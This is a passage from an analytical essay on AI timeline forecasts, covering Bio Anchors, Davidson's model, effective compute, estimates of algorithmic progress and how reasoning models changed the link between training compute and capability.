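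Cotra's bad estimate was the growth of the conversion rate, which is where one would expect a forecast built on an input metric to fail. Like Albert Yu in the 1989 Intel forecast, Cotra predicted the familiar metric fairly well but was too cautious about how much each unit of it would deliver. Calling this "one parameter" wrongly suggests that the error could just as easily have occurred anywhere else in the model.

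Crox's evaluation also suggests that more than one parameter in Davidson's model needed changing. The version used for the evaluation predicted full automation of the economy in 2040. Crox raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. (Alexander's figures of 3.6 and 10.7 are slightly different versions of the same comparison.) Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ effective FLOP, based on an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

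| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and built several scenarios, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2035 and a mean of 2030. The faster growth alone brought the date only to 2034, although Alexander cites the 2030 date as a sign that better growth figures fix the model. Lowering the requirement had a larger effect, but that change rests on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admits is hard to support with data.

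Alexander argues that the choice of horizon anchor matters little next to the growth rates. That seems wrong for Bio Anchors as well, because at 3.6-fold growth a year, the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors would take more than 12 years to cover. He also rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, but this confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, while the time horizon that AI evaluators measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Cotra expected that a system trained on short examples might learn to handle longer tasks, so success on long tasks doesn't count against her short-horizon anchor and, if anything, makes a low compute requirement more plausible.

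The "one wrong parameter" reading is mostly right about the growth of inputs between 2020 and 2025. That failure was mild because the metric kept its meaning and a few years of new data were enough to correct the rate. Nobody can yet check whether the reading is right about the date itself. The updated model matches what many people now expect, but those expectations could also be wrong, and there is almost no time left for Crox's most aggressive scenario, full automation in 2026, to happen.

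### When algorithms also depend on compute

The models differ on whether algorithmic progress would slow if spending on computation slowed. In Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach, it would continue at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers need computation to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress would slow too.

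Their model forecasts time horizons instead of TAI. Let $A$ be the algorithmic gain and $E$ the compute that researchers use for experiments. The rate of improvement is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$, $g_A$, is proportional to $E^\lambda / A^\beta$. This ratio is constant only when $E^\lambda$ and $A^\beta$ grow at the same rate, which gives $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\, g_E$.

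The model also assumes that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, with exponent $\gamma$. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at rate $g$, the time horizon grows at

$$g_H = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

The factors multiplying $g$ are constant, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. The conversion rate still rises, but growth in compute limits how fast.

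To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

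Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the formula predicts that AI systems will complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

The forecast depends on a constant relationship between compute and time horizon, which may already have changed. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. By April 2026, other forecasters were estimating a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Part of the change came from a revised test, but if the rest is real, either compute growth has sped up by more than half or each unit of compute now adds more to the time horizon. The model also excludes a possibility central to Davidson's model, that AI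 researchers could speed up algorithmic progress without extra compute.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most regularly updated model of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead have revised it since its release in December 2025. Its first milestone, the automated coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version estimated the effective compute required for this milestone from the time horizon an automated coder would need. As in Davidson's model, AI systems speed up the research that raises the conversion rate.

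The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now expected time horizons to double faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that cut alone brings his date forward by about six months.

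By August, the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite length does. It added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030, while employees at Anthropic put their own uplift at about 4.

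This simplified version doesn't use computation. The full model still does, but the group now displays a capability index by default instead of effective compute. It calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". Inside the model, the index is the logarithm of effective compute on a different scale, so the change is smaller than it seems.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the parameters and all three use the same projection of effective compute. An error in that projection would move all three dates in the same direction.

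| Model | Milestone | How the conversion rate changes | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bio Anchors | Transformative AI | Fixed trend with a ceiling | about 2050 |
| Davidson | Full automation | Rises with research by people and AI | 2043, or about 2030 in Crox's update |
| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | Uncertain trend and ceiling | 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks, 50% success | Rises in proportion to compute growth | 2033 |
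| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | Automated coder | Rises with research by people and AI | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |

The dates in the table are for different milestones. An automated coder could arrive years before AI transforms the economy, so a date of 2028 for one doesn't contradict 2033 or later for another.

The August update moved the AI Futures dates slightly earlier and clarified that they assume development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project had not published a newer timelines update by late November. Cotra's median had moved to 2040 by 2022, and Alexander puts most current forecasts of human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

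## What happens when better algorithms are counted as extra compute?

Counting better algorithms as extra compute gives forecasters one number they can keep using when methods change. This measure has remained usable through some very large changes since 2012. But how much compute a better algorithm counts as depends on how much compute developers use and which older method is the baseline. Estimates of how fast algorithms for language models improve range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold a year, and that difference can move a forecast by eight years.

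### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, and an older method would have needed $10^{25}$ FLOP to do equally well. The ratio, 10, is called the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so the developer has $10^{25}$ effective FLOP in terms of the older method, much as an LED bulb has a "60-watt equivalent". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

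To decide what counts as doing equally well, researchers often use a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to fall as a power of training compute $C$. Write this reducible part as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. To match a new model trained with $C$, the old method needs an amount $C_{\text{old}}$ such that

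$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha} = b\,C^{-\beta}, \quad\text{so}\quad C_{\text{old}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

Dividing by $C$ gives the gain:

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}.$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. A single multiplier then describes the improvement completely, and a small experiment is enough to find it. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with compute. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.06$, the power is 0.2, so each 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by ten. An improvement that shows a gain of 2 in a test at $10^{18}$ FLOP would have a gain of 20 at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

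Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue after developers stop inventing new algorithms. In the same example, if developers use four times as much compute every year, the gain from one old invention rises by a factor of $4^{0.2}$, or 32%, a year. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the gain rises by only 8% a year. A forecaster who mistook the 32% for the pace of new ideas would wrongly keep it in the forecast after the slowdown.

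The formula also assumes that both methods approach the same irreducible loss. If the old method levels off at a loss of 2.0 and the new one reaches 1.9, no amount of compute would let the old method catch up, so the gain is undefined, like memory per tube for a computer with no tubes. The gain becomes hard to use well before that point. With $\alpha = 0.05$, halving the old method's distance from its limit takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as much compute. A new method that gets close to the old one's limit will therefore have a calculated gain too large for anyone to check by training the old method.

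### What produced the gains

The best-known estimate for language models is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Epoch AI analysed 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. That is about a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which suggests that inventions arrived steadily.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a small Transformer, the neural-network design from 2017 that most language models now use. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. No single swap doubled the compute needed. Using an older way of encoding word order multiplied it by 1.44, for instance, and using an older activation function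 multiplied it by 1.17.

The components helped even less in combination. Multiplying their separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but it measured only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T, so replacing parts one by one exaggerates how much each contributes.

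They then trained Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a leading design for language before 2017) of increasing size to see whether any gain grew with scale. The fitted powers were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Putting these into the formula gives $0.093/0.067 - 1 = 0.39$, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

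Changing how developers divided compute between model size and training data also had effects that grew with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws, without training new models, to calculate the benefit of switching to the Chinchilla approach. The table gives their totals for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

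| Change | Gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the paper's reading of the Epoch AI study.

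The exact total is unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two powers by 25% either way, while keeping the curve at its measured value for $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two big changes still made up most of it. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a few changes produced most of the gain and that they needed growing compute to do so.

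### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Each model in the series is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress in that comparison is zero.

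The estimate of zero depends on assuming that the mixture of experts is worth the same at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that put the advantage at 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that put it at 20-fold at $10^{20}$. In both, the advantage kept growing with scale. A better estimate would be above zero, but still different from the one for LSTMs.

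This matters for any forecast that states its requirement in the methods of a particular year. Bio Anchors used the methods of 2020, when Transformers were already standard. Of the 3,360-fold gain, the move from LSTMs to Transformers supplied 352, which leaves about 9.5. On these figures, a forecaster updating Bio Anchors to 2023 should credit algorithms with a factor of roughly ten, or slightly less because a few of the smaller improvements came before 2020. Crediting the full 3,360 would count the Transformer twice, once in the requirement and again in the gain. (The factor of ten leaves out better data and any training after the main run, so the true figure could well be higher.)

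Forethought also used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate how much efficiency would have risen if compute had not grown. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

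### Why the estimates disagree

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers, Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, used this method and found gains of about 1.7-fold a year. The method can produce nonsense when applied to only a few models. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold.

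Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model to many more results. They linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them, which put 179 AI models on one capability scale. They then assumed

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b,$$

where $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. To find $k$, they compared small and large models within each generation of Meta's Llama, which shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six.

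That answer is very sensitive to $k$. Two generations of Llama gave estimates of fourfold and fivefold progress a year, but Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and the full range was from no progress to 50-fold. When $k$ is small, growth in compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to let $k$ change over time, so their method can't separate new ideas from old ones that work better at scale.

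More recent data count against the idea that the fast estimates come from comparing Transformers with LSTMs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released from October 2022 onwards, well after the switch to Transformers. They separated progress shared across the industry from the advantages of particular companies and models. Shared progress alone cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

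Mertens and colleagues also found that better algorithms helped small models much more than the best ones. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold. At the frontier, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, and 80–90% of the top models' performance came from scale. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, may explain part of this difference. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers usually don't count the teacher's compute, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. But distillation is more useful for matching a level someone has already reached than for going beyond it. A rate of algorithmic progress measured on small models can therefore be far too high for forecasting the best ones.

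Better data may have mattered more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Patel and Han describe these gains as mostly independent, but multiplying them gives 44-fold, while the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. As with the Transformer components, multiplying separate gains overstates the total. Patel and Han also expect their yearly figure to be too low for large models, because some of the recipe changes only help at larger scales.

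*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averaged four earlier estimates, with half the weight on a study of inference compute, and got 2.5-fold a year. Anson Ho's personal best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year, which covers all training, including training after the main run.

| Estimate | Coverage | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–19 | 1.7 |
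| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models, 2012–23 | about 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models relative to LSTMs, 2012–23 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models on a combined capability scale | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2023–24 | about 3.5 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, data and recipes, 2019–25 | 1.57 |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates | 2.5 |
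| Anson Ho, personal best guess, 2026 | All training of language models | 10 (80% interval 2–50) |

The spread greatly affects the dates. In the earlier example, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year, closing the gap takes 16 years. If they improve tenfold a year, it takes just under eight. The ends of Anson Ho's interval give 14 years and a little over five.

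Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because these researchers measured different things. A forecaster who wants to know when the best models will reach a given level should prefer a rate measured at the frontier against a recent baseline. None of the estimates fits that description well. Ho and colleagues' estimate probably comes closest, but it has one of the widest ranges.

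### The case for effective compute

Still, effective compute has done better than most of the metrics in earlier cases. Researchers could still compare old and new language models in the same unit after developers moved from LSTMs to Transformers, then changed how they divided compute and where they got their data. Tube counts couldn't be used to compare older computers with those built on magnetic-core logic. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, even though their capability scores used no information about compute.

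There is also direct evidence that the gains are real. Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. From this and similar comparisons, Ho estimates that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

Scale dependence doesn't have to spoil a forecast. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the measured trend already includes whatever the growing scale adds, so extending it will give the right answer even though some of the progress credited to algorithms depends on scale. The forecast becomes unreliable if compute growth changes. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizons implies the same, but because researchers need compute for experiments. Forethought is less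 sure about the direction of the effect, since larger scales may allow kinds of improvement that nobody could find at smaller ones. In that case, past rates are a poor guide to what researchers could do with a fixed but very large amount of compute.

A more serious weakness is that effective compute can account for a new method only after people have used it at scale. At about $10^{15}$ FLOP, the Transformer was only around six times as efficient as the LSTM, and someone who relied on that test would have badly underestimated its advantage at $10^{22}$ FLOP. A nominal horsepower calculated from an engine's measured power has the same limitation, because someone has to test the engine first.

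### Has AI-assisted research changed the rate?

AI companies now report that AI speeds up their research, which should make algorithms improve faster. Nobody outside the companies can measure this well yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and they list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns.

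Capability scores show an acceleration, but it came too early to be good evidence that reasoning models sped up progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on their scale. This was months before the first reasoning models, which they think drove much of the later improvement. Their test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

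Cunningham and colleagues addressed the question indirectly by asking how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without additional staff or compute if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the gain per point stayed constant, a ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9%, compared with four times at 15%. By this rough estimate, AI already helps researchers, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising.

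Tadepalli's result is closer to even odds. For acceleration to sustain itself in that model, efficiency must grow faster than research effort. Tadepalli estimates continuous annual growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. A second condition concerns the range of research tasks that AI can do. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the result more than all the other inputs combined. Using Patel and Han's 1.57-fold estimate for efficiency growth lowers the ratio to 0.5, while Anson Ho's tenfold estimate raises it to 2.7. These substitutions are loose because both estimates describe efficiency in training models, while Tadepalli's condition concerns efficiency in running them. Still, the published estimates differ too much to settle whether AI research could speed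 itself up without more compute.

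## Have reasoning models weakened training compute as a measure of AI?

Reasoning models have weakened training compute as a measure of AI. Since late 2024, models that work through a problem at length before answering have often beaten models that took more compute to train. On the available figures, this brought forecast dates forward by roughly one to four years, much less than the error in Bio Anchors. Better pretraining may still account for about half of recent progress. The change is a bigger problem for laws that use total training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny than it is for forecasts.

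### Learning from problems and thinking for longer

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Everything they do to the model afterwards is called post-training. For a reasoning model, the most important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. The steps that lead to correct answers become more likely in future. Models trained this way learn to write long chains of thought, in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw its first convincing results in mid-2023. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

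Early reasoning training raised scores a lot for the compute it used. Reinforcement learning took DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI also compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely changed either score.

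Part of o1's gain came from using more compute for each answer. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for every token it writes. With 100 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about $10^{14}$ FLOP, while an answer that needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about $10^{16}$. If training took $10^{25}$ FLOP, a billion of the longer answers would use about as much compute as training.

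OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted the model's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both charts, which showed compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI also reported that o1, with the same weights (the values set in training), scored higher when it made more attempts at each problem. It averaged 74% with one attempt, scored 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts, and reached 93% when a separate scoring program was used to choose among 1,000 attempts.

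If accuracy rises with the logarithm of both kinds of compute, a simple formula for it is

$$S = a\log_{10} T + b\log_{10} I + c,$$

where $T$ is training compute and $I$ is inference compute per answer. A developer who increases $I$ tenfold can then reduce $T$ by a factor of $10^{b/a}$ and get the same accuracy. If $b$ is half of $a$, for example, tenfold inference compute replaces about threefold training compute. OpenAI left the numbers off its compute axes, so its charts can't supply $a$ and $b$. The formula also fails near 100% accuracy, and on problems that a model can't solve however long it works. Still, it shows why a training total no longer determines one level of capability. A forecaster also needs to know how much compute the model may use on each answer.

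### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In early 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an attempt to get a better model mainly through more pretraining. It used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed on or above it. Scaling had therefore worked about as well as expected, but other developers had found cheaper ways to get similar gains. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

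GPT-5 came out that August and beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, though it very likely took less compute to train. Rough estimates put GPT-5's training compute near $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and GPT-4.5's above $10^{26}$. Each earlier generation had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at $10^{27}$ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the new reasoning methods could match its performance with a tenth of the pretraining, the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would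 have needed more time, experiments and training problems than it had, and it was under competitive pressure to release a model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a more direct comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss but different capability must therefore differ in what happened after pretraining. The table's figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, and the capability scores are from an internal Anthropic index.

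| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | all three nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | all three nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | all three nearly equal | 140 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-best capability score. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which supports Epoch AI's guess that one was the basis for the other. The largest step among the Claude models came with Claude 3.7, the first that could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable because each company measures loss on its own code.

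### What is known about the models of 2026

There is little public evidence on this, since the leading companies rarely publish training compute. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capability, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, some of the best models of 2026 apparently took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was almost two years old.

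*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year, and a $200 million training run would be half of one percent of this. The rest pays for experiments, other training runs and answers to users. Experiments already took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Tracking only the final training run would therefore miss both how much compute the industry uses and most of the growth in that use.

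Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, reasoning that the savings couldn't last. Reinforcement learning started at about 1% of pretraining compute and was growing roughly tenfold every four months, so it would catch up with a fixed pretraining budget in eight months. After that, expanding reinforcement learning further would require expanding the whole budget. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute figure needed to test this forecast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Without training totals, nobody outside the companies can compare the two models as they did GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

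### Compute that the usual count leaves out

Even an exact training total may omit much of the compute behind a model. The usual method adds up the compute for that model's own pretraining and post-training. When a small "student" model is distilled from a large "teacher", this total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to generate the student's examples. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

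Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, causes a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. GPT-4o wrote the text, but phi-4's total excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot went further and used models to generate whole practice environments for reinforcement learning, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers may also train a separate reward model to judge answers, which takes additional compute.

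Training compute is still meaningful, but all this makes totals hard to compare. Counting all of a teacher model's compute toward every student would exaggerate the students' totals, because one teacher can train many students, while counting none of it makes each student look surprisingly efficient. There is no obviously right way to divide it. Tools complicate comparisons further, because o3 scores much higher with tools such as web search than without them, and adding them requires no retraining.

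### How much did the shift change forecasts?

In his 2026 review of Bio Anchors, Scott Alexander treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a kink in the trend, too small to explain the report's error. One critic replies that reasoning models are the kind of shift Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about. The critic argues that they altered the relationship between training compute and capability that Cotra's forecast relied on, even if they were a smaller change than the Transformer.

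Alexander seems right about the size of the effect. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods improve models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An improvement that large would bring a milestone forward by only about one year at the rate effective compute has actually grown, or about two years at the slower rate Bio Anchors forecast.

Kaplan's figures allow a higher estimate. If GPT-4o used about as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 gained a ten-point lead over GPT-4o from ten times the compute. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead would have taken about 160 times the compute, which is worth two to four years. This calculation is very rough because it assumes that all of GPT-4.5's lead came from scale and that each point on the index is equally hard to gain. But even four years is a small part of the gap between Bio Anchors' median of about 2050 and the earlier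 dates that many forecasters now give.

The critic's case against the method is stronger. Bio Anchors used a single requirement to convert training compute into capability, and since 2024 that requirement has depended on how long the system is allowed to think. The original calculation gave forecasters no reason to expect that OpenAI's next major model would be better despite less training. A forecaster who expected only steady algorithmic progress would have attributed the whole change to an unusually good year for algorithms.

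The two sides also need to know whether this was a single jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale. If the acceleration ended once it caught up, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Evidence from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, suggests that the gains have lasted longer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. The result barely depended on the kind of text used to measure pretraining. But 18 months is a short period, and reinforcement learning was still scaling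 up for much of it.

Researchers can't easily separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer answers either, because both spread at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around then on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up. If so, the new methods have raised the capability gained per unit of training compute much more for some tasks than for others.

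### Why pretraining still matters

Ivanov's result also means that about half of the progress at the open-weight frontier went along with better pretraining. At OpenAI, the balance seems to have changed over time. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that it had kept out of their training. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

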